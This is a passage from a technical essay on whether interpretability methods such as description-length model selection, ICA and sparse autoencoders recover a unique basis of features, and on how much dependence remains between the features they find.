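De Mulatier and colleagues chose the name because they conjecture that these models are the least complex of all models with the same numbers of coefficients and independent operators. They checked this for up to four spins. The conjecture fits the finding of Beretta and colleagues that the simplest models concentrate their interactions on the fewest spins, since a complete block concentrates them as much as possible.

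### Scoring a model in bits

The score is the model's evidence, which is the probability it gives to the whole dataset, averaged over all possible values of its coefficients. For most models this average is hard to compute, but for a block it has an exact formula. A block of r variables has 2ʳ states and can give them any probabilities, so only the counts matter. If state v occurs k_v times in N observations, the evidence of the block is

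Γ(2^(r−1)) / Γ(N + 2^(r−1)) × Π Γ(k_v + ½) / √π

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The evidence of a model is the product of the evidence of its blocks, with a factor of one half per observation for each variable it leaves out. The average uses Jeffreys' prior, a standard weighting that does not depend on how we choose to express the coefficients.

We can get the same number by predicting the observations one at a time, starting with half an observation credited to each state. After m observations, k of them in a given state, we predict that state next with probability (k + ½)/(m + 2^(r−1)). The product of the probabilities we gave to the observed states is the evidence, and its negative base-2 logarithm is the number of bits needed to encode the data with these predictions. For large N, this number agrees with the description length in the previous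 section.

Large blocks require extra bits because of the credits. A block of ten variables has 1,024 states and a total credit of 512 observations, so its predictions stay poor until there are far more than 512 observations. A variable on its own has a total credit of only one observation. Merging two blocks therefore shortens the description only if the dependence between them saves more bits than the extra states add.

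The formula uses neither interaction order nor the original variables. Alice and Bob would get the same counts for corresponding blocks, and so the same scores.

For the same reason, the score cannot select coordinates inside a block. The pairs {s₁, s₂}, {s₁, s₁s₂} and {s₂, s₁s₂} are different labels for the same four states. A block of three variables has 28 possible bases and a block of four has 840, all with equal scores. This is a serious limitation for finding features, because the evidence can show which variables belong together without showing what the variables are.

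### Finding the variables, then the blocks

Nine variables allow about 10¹⁵³ spin models, of which about 10²⁰ are minimally complex. Even 10²⁰ is too many to compare one by one, so de Mulatier and colleagues split the search into two steps.

They begin with models in which every block contains a single variable. Models of this kind that use all n variables are equally complex, so the best one is the one that fits best, which means its variables have the lowest total entropy. A variable with the values +1 and −1 has less entropy the further its average is from zero, so the algorithm, like the greedy search of Painsky and colleagues, takes the most biased product operators first and skips any that is a product of those it already has. Taking the best available operator each time gives the best possible set here, although it can be a poor strategy in other searches.

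In the noisy coins example, the algorithm takes s₁s₂s₃ first, because its average is 0.8. The other six products all average zero, so it has to pick two of them arbitrarily.

The second step groups the selected operators into blocks. Nine operators can be grouped in 115,975 ways, including those that leave some operators out, and a laptop can score them all in less than a second. For larger systems, the algorithm starts with every operator in its own block and repeatedly merges the two blocks whose union raises the evidence most.

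Finding the basis for n variables takes about n × 2ⁿ operations, or roughly 4,600 for nine variables and 840 million for 25. *Modeling Discrete Data with High-Order Vector Potts Models* (De Clercq, Moody and de Mulatier, 2026) gives about 25 variables as the practical limit. One layer of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, which would take more than 10²³⁴ operations even if each dimension were only on or off.

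A shortcut is to consider only products of up to, say, four variables, rewrite the data in the best basis found, and repeat until the basis stops changing. Repetition can in principle reach products of any order. But a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents has about 302 million pairs and 15 quadrillion groups of four, so even this shortcut would probably have to stop at pairs. The shortcut also loses part of the method's appeal, because the limit of four applies to the variables the analyst started with, so Alice and Bob may again end up with different bases.

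The shortcut can also miss better models. De Mulatier and colleagues applied it to about a million people's answers to a 50-question test designed to measure five personality traits. The model it found needed about 1.1 bits more per person than one that grouped the questions by trait. Even with an exhaustive search in both steps, the method relies on the unproven hypothesis that the best blocks can always be built from the most biased operators.

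The search also needs more observations than variables. With 24,576 latents and 10,000 observations, at least 14,576 independent products would be constant across the sample, whatever the latents represented. They would have zero entropy, so the algorithm would choose them first.

### Independent sources in binary data

The first step amounts to the binary ICA of the previous section. *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields* (Yeredor, 2010) had already proposed the same kind of search for that problem. Comon's condition for a unique answer allows one Gaussian source, but Yeredor's is stricter and allows no fair coins among the sources. If s₁ is a fair coin and s₂ is an independent biased one, the pairs {s₁, s₂} and {s₁s₂, s₂} are equally good.

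Yeredor shows that if no source is constant or a fair coin, any set of pairwise independent mixtures must be the sources themselves, as in Comon's theorem. The search by description length therefore has a unique answer for binary data with biased, independent sources. With enough data, it recovers the sources, and the evidence favors a separate block for each one, because merging blocks would add states without improving the predictions.

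Without independent sources, a gauge transformation may achieve very little. Painsky and colleagues averaged over all possible distributions of n binary variables and proved that, as n grows, the variables in the best gauge have an average entropy close to 1 bit, the same as with no transformation. A gauge transformation has only n² adjustable entries, while the distribution has 2ⁿ probabilities. The result may not apply to neural networks, because the latents of a sparse autoencoder are mostly off, unlike variables in a typical distribution of this kind. But it means we can't assume that a good gauge exists and that we only need enough computing power to find it.

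### Animals and dogs

When features are hierarchical, this kind of search can depart from the description a person would give. Suppose a variable for "animal" is active on 20% of inputs, and one for "dog" is active on 5%, and only when "animal" is also active. Their entropies are 0.722 and 0.286 bits, and their joint entropy is 0.884 bits. Their mutual information, which for two variables equals total correlation, is therefore 0.124 bits.

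We can replace "animal" with "animal but not dog", which is active on 15% of inputs and has an entropy of 0.610 bits. The joint entropy is unchanged, so the mutual information falls to 0.012 bits. The replacement is a gauge transformation because "animal but not dog" is active exactly when only one of "animal" and "dog" is active. This holds because "dog" is never active without "animal".

| Variables | Active on | Mutual information in bits |
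|---|---|---|
| animal; dog | 20%; 5% | 0.124 |
| animal but not dog; dog | 15%; 5% | 0.012 |
| animal; animal but not dog | 20%; 15% | 0.448 |

The first step of the search therefore selects the split code in the second row over the hierarchy that a person would name. The same happens whenever a broad variable is active on less than half of the inputs, because what remains after removing a narrower one is rarer and so has lower entropy. This step replaces the broad variable with that remainder even if the network represents the variable clearly and uses it constantly. The result is much like absorption in sparse autoencoders.

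The second step changes this conclusion. "Dog" and "animal but not dog" still depend on each other slightly, because they are never active together. By the evidence formula, putting them in one block gives a shorter description once there are more than about 270 inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the description is about 115 bits shorter. Once they are merged, all three rows of the table have exactly the same score, so the score no longer favors the split code over the hierarchy. The output still contains the split code only because the first step produced the block in that form.

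De Mulatier and colleagues ran a test that produced a block of this kind. They generated 100,000 observations of nine binary variables that had only three joint states, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The algorithm found seven products that never changed and one block of two operators. One operator was −1 in 20% of observations and the other in 30%, and they were never −1 together. The model reproduced the data perfectly and gave the block's fourth possible state zero probability. An equally good description would have used one variable that was −1 in half of the observations and a second that was −1 only in some of those, like "animal" and "dog".

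### Agreements on the Supreme Court

The same researchers analysed the votes of nine US Supreme Court justices in 895 cases, coding conservative votes as +1 and liberal votes as −1. The algorithm compared all 511 products of these votes and selected nine. Eight are products of two votes, which equal +1 when the two justices agree. The ninth is one justice's own vote. The paired justices have similar politics. De Clercq and colleagues report that Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas voted the same way in 93% of cases, while Sandra Day O'Connor and Stephen Breyer, who agreed least of the eight pairs, did so in 78%.

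The search allowed interactions of any order, so the low order of the result is a finding about the votes rather than an assumption. By contrast, when de Mulatier and colleagues applied the method to 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each reduced to 121 binary cells, many of the selected products involved more than two cells.

Without a model, it takes 9 bits to record the votes in one case. The best block model of the justices' own votes puts the five more conservative justices in one block and the four more liberal ones in another, and needs 5.32 bits per case. The best model found using agreements needs 5.08. The saving of 0.24 bits per case adds up to about 210 bits over the whole dataset, which is very strong evidence for the change of variables.

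Even so, the data came from nine justices casting votes, not from the agreements between them. An agreement is a relation between two justices, and neither of them decided it. If we had only the votes and didn't know what a court was, we would pick the wrong units by choosing the shortest description. We would still learn something true and useful about the court, namely which justices tended to vote together.

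The papers also differ in the ninth variable, which is Thomas's vote in the 2021 analysis and Scalia's in the 2026 one. The two justices agreed so often that the swap probably makes little difference to the description length. But someone who wanted to know whose vote was fundamental would get a different answer from each paper.

### More than two values

De Clercq and colleagues extend the method to variables with any number of values, q. A gauge transformation now adds multiples of the variables and keeps the remainder after division by q, and a block of r variables has qʳ states instead of 2ʳ. The evidence formula is otherwise the same. When q is greater than 3, pairwise independence no longer guarantees full independence. Yeredor gives an example with three independent five-valued sources, none of them uniform. Two of the sources and the sum of all three are pairwise independent but not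 fully independent.

De Clercq and colleagues then reanalysed the same Supreme Court votes as if each justice could have cast three, four or five different kinds of vote, although only two ever occurred. The selected products joined the same pairs of justices every time, but the blocks were less stable. In the analysis that used the justices' own votes, the original two blocks remained with three values, the conservative block split with four, and the liberal block split with five.

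The blocks split because the method gives credit to joint states that nobody observed. Five justices with two possible votes each have 32 joint states and a total credit of 16 observations. With five possible votes each, they have 3,125 states and a credit of 1,562.5 observations, more than the 895 real ones. Smaller blocks then give a shorter description, even though the justices' votes depend on each other exactly as before. The blocks therefore partly reflect which votes the analyst considered possible in advance.

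De Clercq and colleagues also tested two ways of discretizing answers, which means converting them into a fixed number of values. The data were 602,591 people's answers to the personality test, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). In one scheme, they converted the answers directly, so that "neutral" was the middle value when there were three. In the other, they measured each answer against the average for its question. Most people reject the statement "I insult others", for example, so a neutral answer to it shows more agreement than average.

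The two schemes produced different blocks, and the five traits were clearer when the answers were measured against the average, particularly with three or five values. De Clercq and colleagues did not search for a new basis here, so the differences came entirely from how the answers were converted. Description length could not have chosen between the schemes, because they keep different information about the original answers and their totals are not comparable. Even if the totals were comparable, choosing the lower one would not always select the scheme with the clearer traits, which needed more bits per person with three values (66 against 58) but fewer with five (88 against 93).

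Network activations raise the same problem, since they are continuous and someone has to choose the threshold between "off" and "on". De Clercq and colleagues leave an extension to continuous data for future work.

### Has the arbitrariness moved?

Choosing the basis by description length does avoid the objection that Beretta and colleagues raised against pairwise models. If Alice and Bob both search the whole family of block models, their starting labels cannot affect which models score best.

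We still have to choose the evidence formula's prior over the probabilities of the states, and the Supreme Court test showed that the blocks can change with the number of states the prior covers. We also have to choose the family of models. A block allows all its interactions or none, so the family cannot directly describe overlapping groups, such as a feature that interacts with two others that do not interact with each other. De Mulatier and colleagues say that they are looking for the most likely simple model, not trying to reconstruct the one that generated the data.

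The choice of which recodings to permit is the hardest to justify. Gauge transformations preserve the family of block models, but other families of recodings would preserve other families of models. As the previous section described, an unrestricted relabelling of the states can make the variables in typical binary data almost independent, which gauge transformations generally cannot. A critic can ask why, if independence is so valuable, we should allow only gauge transformations.

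A supporter of description length can reasonably reply that we should also count the bits needed to state the recoding itself. Painsky and colleagues do this when they use binary ICA to compress data. In their example with 20 mixed sources, stating the gauge transformation takes 400 bits, or 0.04 bits per observation over 10,000 observations. Stating an arbitrary relabelling of the million or so joint states would take about 19.5 million bits, far more than the 200,000 bits of raw data. So description length can favour one class of recodings over another, at least when the alternative is a relabelling with no pattern.

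The reply is less effective against nonlinear recodings that follow a short rule, because the length of a rule depends on the language we write it in. A difficulty also arises within the gauge transformations. De Mulatier and colleagues give every model the same prior probability, so a product of two variables takes as many bits to state as a product of 50. If we assigned more bits to longer products, which seems natural when measuring description length, the score would again depend on the starting variables and would favour low order. That might be reasonable for neurons with a ReLU, whose axes the architecture privileges, but it would need a separate justification in a residual stream.

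## Whether the search returns the same basis each time

The uniqueness theorems describe the best possible basis and usually assume unlimited data. Researchers have a finite sample and an algorithm that can stop at a local optimum, a basis that no small change improves even though a better one exists. Two searches can therefore return different bases even when only one is best.

A disagreement between runs means different things depending on what the researchers changed. If they changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values, the algorithm's result depends on where it starts. If they changed the data sample, part of the result may reflect chance patterns in one sample. If they changed the number of latents, they changed the problem itself, and each size could have its own unique best dictionary.

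Agreement between runs can also mislead when they share a seed, because they start from the same values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another team match latents between neighbouring layers. Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs from one seed on two different text collections, and the matched directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. But the latents later in the order seemed to have moved little from their starting values, so some of that agreement was there before training.

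### Fitting ICA to GPT-2

FastICA often fails to converge on language model activations. Liu and Han fitted it to a million activations from each of the 12 residual-stream layers of GPT-2 Small. Only two layers met the standard convergence criterion, which requires every direction to have almost stopped changing.

They then started dividing each activation by its length, because a few tokens have extremely large activations that can dominate the fit. They also started accepting a layer if 95% of its directions had stopped turning.

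| Activations per layer | Directions that must stop | Layers accepted, raw | Layers accepted, divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | all | 2 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | all | 2 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 6 | 10 |

A layer accepted under the looser rule can have up to 38 of its 768 directions still changing. Liu and Han keep these directions for inspection but flag them as unstable, and they avoid relying on them for claims that depend on convergence. If a layer fails the looser rule too, they halve the number of components and try again, stopping at 16.

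The stopping rule compares each direction only with its own previous position, so convergence doesn't show that a second run would return the same basis. After whitening, an activation in 768 dimensions has an average squared length of 768, so in a sample of only 1,000 activations, a typical one supplies about 77% of the variance along the direction that points at it. FastICA can easily find such directions, and they would change with the sample. Yet in the first row of the table, nine layers passed the strict test with 1,000 activations, one more than with a million.

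The changes that help FastICA converge also weaken the theoretical case for a unique answer. Dividing each activation by its length breaks ICA's guarantee of finding the same sources after any invertible linear change of coordinates, because stretching an axis changes the lengths of different activations by different factors. It also puts every activation on a sphere, where continuous coordinates cannot be exactly independent, although the dependence may be slight in 768 dimensions. Using fewer components requires the analyst to choose a subspace, and FastICA implementations usually keep the directions of greatest variance, which also depend on the original coordinates.

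Liu and Han's convergence figures do not show whether the search returns the same basis each time. A direct test would be to fit ICA to each layer several times, from different starting rotations and on separate halves of the data, and match the components across fits. Refitting ICA takes little compute, so this test would need far less than the equivalent test for SAEs.

### SAEs trained from different seeds

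Paulo and Belrose ran this kind of test on SAEs. They trained two, with 32,768 latents each, on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions, which detect a latent, and once for the decoder directions, which write it back into the activation. They counted a latent as shared if it was matched to the same latent in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

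Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. These percentages are low for a method that is supposed to find a network's features, but they are far above chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions almost always have a similarity between −0.15 and 0.15.

Even after Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. That share fell more and more slowly as they added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that keeps falling towards zero.

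Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words. So a single run can miss an interpretable latent, and an analyst cannot dismiss the differences between runs as noise.

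Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and measured the average similarity of matched decoder directions, which reached 0.80 for TopK. This is compatible with the 42%, because they used smaller SAEs, averaged the similarities instead of applying a threshold, and chose the settings that gave the most consistent results. The two papers' results conflict on architecture. Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent designs, while Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose made that comparison on GPT-2, so the ranking may depend on the model or the training settings.

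Both papers found that common latents are more stable than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' data, the 127 rarest latents averaged a similarity of 0.51, and the 33 most frequent averaged 0.96. Song and colleagues also had a language model rate how similar the written descriptions of matched latents were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, and pairs below 0.11 scored 1.7. Matched latents with low similarity therefore usually represent different things.

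### When one latent matches several

One-to-one matching can make two runs look more different than they are. If one run has a single latent for family words and the other has separate latents for "mom" and "dad", at least one of those two must be matched with an unrelated latent.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, avoid this by using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. They give each latent mass in proportion to its average squared activity, which they call its energy, and then move the mass of one dictionary onto the other. The penalty for moving mass between two latents is zero if they always fire in proportion and 2 if they never fire together. Mass from one latent can go to several others, so the method can match a latent to the two it splits into. An even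 split still has a penalty of about 0.59, so it does not count as perfect agreement.

They compared SAEs from five seeds at two sizes on each of three models, including GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The strongest latents, which held half of the energy, accounted for 16 to 29% of the total discrepancy. The weakest, which held a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40%. Instability is therefore a smaller problem for describing most of what is in an activation than for compiling a complete list of features.

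Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that two latents can point in the same direction and never fire together, or point in perpendicular directions and always fire together. So the measured share of latents that two runs have in common depends on whether the researchers compare the latents' directions or their activity.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

The analyst chooses the number of latents, and this choice affects what the latents represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They asked whether any size gives canonical units, meaning a unique, complete set of parts that cannot be divided further.

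Inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent has added missing information. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the new latent has to replace an old one. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 of these relative to one with 768, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". Reconstruction error fell with every doubling in size, so there was no sign that even the largest SAE was complete.

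In the second test, Leask and colleagues checked whether the latents of a large SAE can be broken down. They trained a smaller SAE, with 2,304 latents, to reconstruct the large one's 49,152 decoder directions. The smaller SAE reconstructed a latent for Albert Einstein as a combination of science, Germany, famous people and a few other things. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

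This result is weaker than the first. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found leave nearly half of a typical latent unexplained. The second SAE was also a sparse dictionary whose size the researchers chose, so it can't show that its own parts are indivisible. The network may well represent Einstein as a single unit, even if his direction lies close to those for science and Germany.

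Size dependence is a different problem from seed dependence. A small dictionary might have separate latents for three colours and three shapes, while a larger one has a latent for each of the nine combinations. Each could be the unique best dictionary of its size. The objective would then have a single optimum at every size, but the analyst could not use it to determine which size matches the network.

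### Training for consistency

Artificial data can show why runs disagree, because the true features are known. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 features and trained TopK SAEs with 160 latents. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, yet the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Each run's dictionary contained nearly all the features, but the 80 spare latents could duplicate any of them, and different runs used the spares differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, the similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and the similarity between runs fell to 0.60.

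They conclude that agreement between runs is a practical lower bound on how well an SAE recovers the true features. The simulation by Wang and colleagues described earlier is a counterexample, because its standard SAEs were more similar to one another (0.57 on average) than to the true features (0.48). Different runs can evidently make the same mistakes, so consistency doesn't prove that an SAE has found the true features, although it is necessary for finding them.

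Ordered SAEs are designed to improve consistency by giving each latent a fixed place. They are trained to reconstruct as much as possible with the first latent alone, then with the first two together, and so on, so learning the same latents in a different order increases the loss. In the simulation, this raised similarity between runs from 0.57 to 0.66. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the order of the latents became more reproducible, and the earliest latents matched better than in Matryoshka SAEs. But this advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and 2,048 latents, and over the whole dictionary of 4,096 the ordered SAEs were less stable. Ordering seems to concentrate stability in the most important latents and reduce it in the others.

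*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and equally good reconstructions but activate different latents, because of the ambiguity described earlier for directions that share a plane. A stable dictionary is therefore not enough, so the paper also measures how much the sets of active latents overlap, as the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

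They made three changes to TopK, one after another. The first lets activities be negative, so one latent can replace two that point in opposite directions. The second penalizes dictionaries in which latents that are active together are far from perpendicular. The third replaces the one-step encoder with five steps of refinement.

| SAE | Direction similarity, synthetic | Active-set overlap, synthetic | Direction similarity, Pythia-160M | Active-set overlap, Pythia-160M |
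|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| with negative activities | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| and the penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| and the five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On synthetic data, the full method returned almost the same basis each time. On Pythia-160M, allowing negative activities helped most, raising the number of matching latents from about 23 to 31 of the 40 active on a typical input, but adding the five-step encoder undid the gain. On the vision model DINOv2, the penalty gave the best overlap, 0.59 against 0.52 for TopK, and the five-step encoder again lowered the overlap.

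Nelson and colleagues also prove that the dictionary and the activities are nearly unique if reconstruction is accurate, co-active directions are close to perpendicular, and latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The last condition requires that, for each latent, there can be two inputs that share it and no other. This excludes hierarchies, as the earlier theorems for sparse dictionaries do. If a "dog" latent fires only when "animal" does, any two inputs that share "dog" also share "animal".

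### Three explanations for the disagreement

Supporters of ICA and sparse dictionaries can argue that there is one best basis and that current training methods often miss it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to local optima and found that longer training increases the overlap. Nelson and colleagues likewise suspect that most of the remaining disagreement comes from imperfect optimization, though they acknowledge that their SAEs may be too small.

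The paper's own results on Pythia-160M make that explanation less convincing. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions, 0.148 against 0.166 for TopK, but its runs also agreed the least. If every run were approaching the same best dictionary, we would expect better solutions to be more alike. Success on the synthetic data, which was built from a true sparse dictionary, may not carry over because real activations have no such dictionary.

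Someone who thinks that low order is a property of the description would expect this. If many dictionaries describe the activations equally well, the seed determines which one the analyst gets. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes a similar position, recommending that researchers report stability across seeds and treat SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. If the basis is chosen by description length, runs should group the variables into the same blocks but find different axes within each block, because the score does not determine those axes.

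The third explanation is that the network's units are real but are not single directions. If a concept occupies a plane or a curved surface, different runs can cover it with different sets of latents. Nelson and colleagues picture an SAE as a set of flat patches on such a surface. Simple surfaces can't explain all the differences between runs, though. If two runs each space eight latents evenly around a circle, every latent in one run is within 22.5 degrees of a latent in the other. Their similarity is then at least 0.92, so they would count as shared. A concept would need many more than two dimensions to produce similarities near 0.1.

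Measuring agreement alone can't distinguish these explanations, but two further measurements could. Researchers would train many SAEs of the same size on the same activations, with different seeds. First, they would pool the latents of two runs, select the best subset of the original size and continue training. If the result were clearly better than both original dictionaries, neither had been close to the best one. Second, they would group latents that tend to fire together and compare the subspaces the groups span across runs. They would use random groups of the same size as a control, because any large enough group spans the whole space.

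| Explanation | Merging two runs | Agreement after merging | Subspaces of matched groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed optimization | clearly lowers the loss | rises | agree more as the loss falls |
| Equally good descriptions | hardly lowers the loss | stays low | agree no better than the control |
| Units with several dimensions | hardly lowers the loss | stays low | agree much better than the control |

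The description-length view makes the same prediction as the last row, so this experiment would not distinguish a multidimensional unit from a group of separate features that occur together. Researchers would also need to run it on synthetic data with known directions, hierarchies and surfaces, to check that each kind of structure produces the expected pattern. They should report common and rare latents separately, because the common ones already agree well and the explanation for the rare ones may be different.

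## How much dependence remains in the best basis

Even if every run returned the same basis, its coordinates could depend on one another. The uniqueness theorem for ICA applies only when no dependence is left, so if some remains, we need another reason to treat the coordinates as separate features.

### Measuring what is left

Comparing two bases is much easier than measuring the dependence that remains in either of them. When we compare two rotations of whitened activations, the joint negentropy cancels, so we need only the distribution of each coordinate. To measure the remaining dependence, we need the joint distribution too. For example, Liu and Han found that ICA directions in three language models had much higher excess kurtosis than random directions or SAE directions. This is good evidence that coordinates are less dependent in the ICA basis than in a random one, but most of the dependence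 could remain.

We can detect any remaining dependence by shuffling the data. We put the data in a table with one row per activation and one column per coordinate, then shuffle each column separately. This keeps each coordinate's distribution but removes all the dependence between coordinates. If a statistic of the joint data changes by more than chance would explain, the coordinates were dependent.

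The squares of the coordinates can show which pairs of coordinates are still dependent. If two coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of sᵢ²sⱼ² is 1. A higher average means both tend to be large in magnitude on the same inputs, and a lower one means one tends to be small when the other is large. An average of 1 doesn't prove independence, because other kinds of dependence can leave it unchanged.

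Held-out likelihood can measure the remaining dependence in bits. We fit several models to one part of the data and count how many bits each needs to encode the rest. No model can use fewer bits on average than the joint entropy. So if an independent model describes each coordinate accurately, the number of bits another model saves relative to it is a lower bound on the total correlation. Comparing independent, pairwise and third-order models shows how much of the remaining dependence each order accounts for.

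### What ICA leaves in natural images

Vision researchers faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. When they ran ICA on small patches of photographs, it returned edge-like patterns similar to those that neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to most strongly. Some concluded that the cortex uses such patterns because they reduce redundancy. But estimates of how much more dependence ICA removes than simple decorrelation does ranged from under 5% to over 100%.

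Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008, *Natural Image Coding in V1*) reanalysed the colour photographs behind the largest estimate, using about 40,000 patches of 7 × 7 pixels. They compared ICA with random whitening, which removes all linear correlation and then rotates the axes at random. Random whitening lowered the total correlation by 4.07 bits per dimension for colour patches and 3.13 for grey ones. ICA lowered it by only another 0.13 bits for colour and 0.08 for grey, about 3% and 2% of the total reduction.

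A small gain could mean that little dependence was left to remove. To test this, they shuffled each ICA coefficient across patches and rotated the result back to the random basis. A coordinate in that basis is a weighted sum of many ICA coefficients, so if those were independent, it should be nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. After shuffling, the coordinates were nearly Gaussian, with an entropy only 0.001 bits below a Gaussian's. In the real patches the gap was about 0.1 bits, and the coordinates had roughly the sharp peak and heavy tails of a Laplace distribution. Shuffling removed only the dependence between the ICA coefficients, so that dependence must have been substantial.

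They also fitted a model in which whitened patches have no preferred direction. It has two adjustable numbers, which describe how the length of a patch varies, whereas the ICA model for colour patches has more than 10,000.

| Model | Bits saved per dimension, colour | Bits saved per dimension, grey |
|---|---|---|
| ICA | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| No preferred direction | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The savings are measured on held-out patches, relative to random whitening. The ICA model assumes independence, so its shortfall of 0.11 bits for colour patches and 0.20 bits for grey patches is an approximate lower limit on the dependence that remains after ICA. For grey patches, this limit is more than twice the dependence that ICA removed beyond what random whitening removed.

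Contrast is a plausible cause of the remaining dependence, because many coefficients are large at once in a high-contrast patch, whichever axes we choose. The log density of the two-parameter model depends on the square root of the sum of all the squared coordinates, which we can't split into terms for single coordinates and pairs. Its interaction order is therefore as high as the number of coordinates, although one shared quantity accounts for all the dependence. A search for low interaction order would not reveal this simple description.

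The two-parameter model can't be exactly right either. If patches had no preferred direction, ICA would have gained nothing over a random rotation, but it gained a little in every comparison. Image patches favour some axes, but this preference is weak compared with the dependence that remains under any choice of axes.

How much dependence we find also depends on which data we pool. Karklin and Lewicki (2003), in *Learning higher-order structures in natural images*, found that pairs of ICA coefficients looked almost independent over a whole scene but clearly dependent within one region of it. In a patch of wood grain, for instance, the coefficients for edges along the grain vary more than those for edges across it. They modelled this by letting a few hidden variables v set the scale λᵢ of each coefficient:

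log λ = Bv

where B is a matrix of learned weights. With v at zero, the model reduces to ordinary ICA. They trained it with 100 hidden variables on patches from ten photographs, and a typical patch used between five and ten of them. Many of the variables represented where in the patch the contrast lay, and others its orientation or fineness. So the dependence that ICA left contained information about objects and textures. An analyst who pools tokens from every kind of text might similarly miss dependence that is strong within computer code or within French.

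### Estimating components and their dependencies together

ICA can also hide dependence between the true sources. In *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure*, Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues (2015) generated two sources with a correlation of 0.50. ICA returned components with a correlation of 0.01, even in a version that does not require uncorrelated components. These components must be mixtures of the sources, so in a case like this the least-dependent basis does not recover the true sources.

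Their alternative is to estimate the components and the dependencies between them at the same time. The model for the components is

p(s) ∝ exp( −Σ mᵢᵢ|sᵢ| − Σ mᵢⱼ|sᵢ − sⱼ| )

where the second sum runs over pairs and no mᵢⱼ is negative. If every mᵢⱼ is zero, this is ICA with independent Laplace sources. A positive mᵢⱼ makes components i and j tend to have similar values. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is too hard to compute, so Sasaki and colleagues use score matching, which fits the slopes of the log density and doesn't need the constant. In the example above, their method returned components with a correlation of 0.47.

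This method looks for the basis in which a pairwise model fits best, rather than the basis with the least interaction. The model's log density has terms only for single components and pairs, so it rules out third-order dependence. The model also cannot describe components that exclude each other. The method does improve on earlier ones that required the analyst to specify which components depend on which, because a wrong specification can make the components harder to recover.

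Correlated features can bias sparse autoencoders (SAEs) too. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests them on artificial data with increasingly strong correlations between the true features. As the correlations grew, the SAEs explained more of the variance, except for Matryoshka SAEs. But the latents became worse at detecting the true features by one measure and gave mixed results on another. An SAE can improve its reconstruction by mixing features that tend to occur together. Correlation had smaller effects than superposition, and probably smaller effects than hierarchies between features.

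### Leftover dependence in word vectors

For language, the clearest measurements come from word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers learned from the words near it. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, ran ICA on 300-dimensional word vectors and calculated the average product of the two components' squares for every pair of components.

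| Words at the top of each component | Average product of squares |
|---|---|
| "dna", "proteins" and "acid", "hydrogen" | 2.32 |
| "blood", "organs" and "disorder", "mental" | 2.12 |
| "dishes", "sauce" and "beer", "ale" | 1.93 |
| "dishes", "sauce" and "statesman", "philosopher" | 0.99 |

The strongly dependent pairs are related in meaning, and the words that contribute most to the dependence tend to belong to both topics. For the first pair, these words include "ribose" and "deoxyribose", chemicals found in RNA and DNA. Oyama and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4o mini which of two components was more related in meaning to a third. It chose the component with the strongest dependence on the third 69% of the time and the weakly dependent one 27% of the time.

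A value near 2 is clear evidence of dependence, but the dependence may be small. Heavy tails make the variance of the squares large, so a modest correlation between the squares can produce a high average product. For example, if two components each had an excess kurtosis of 8, an average product of 2 would mean a correlation of only 0.1 between their squares. The figures also can't be converted into bits, so we can't use them to calculate what fraction of the original dependence ICA removed.

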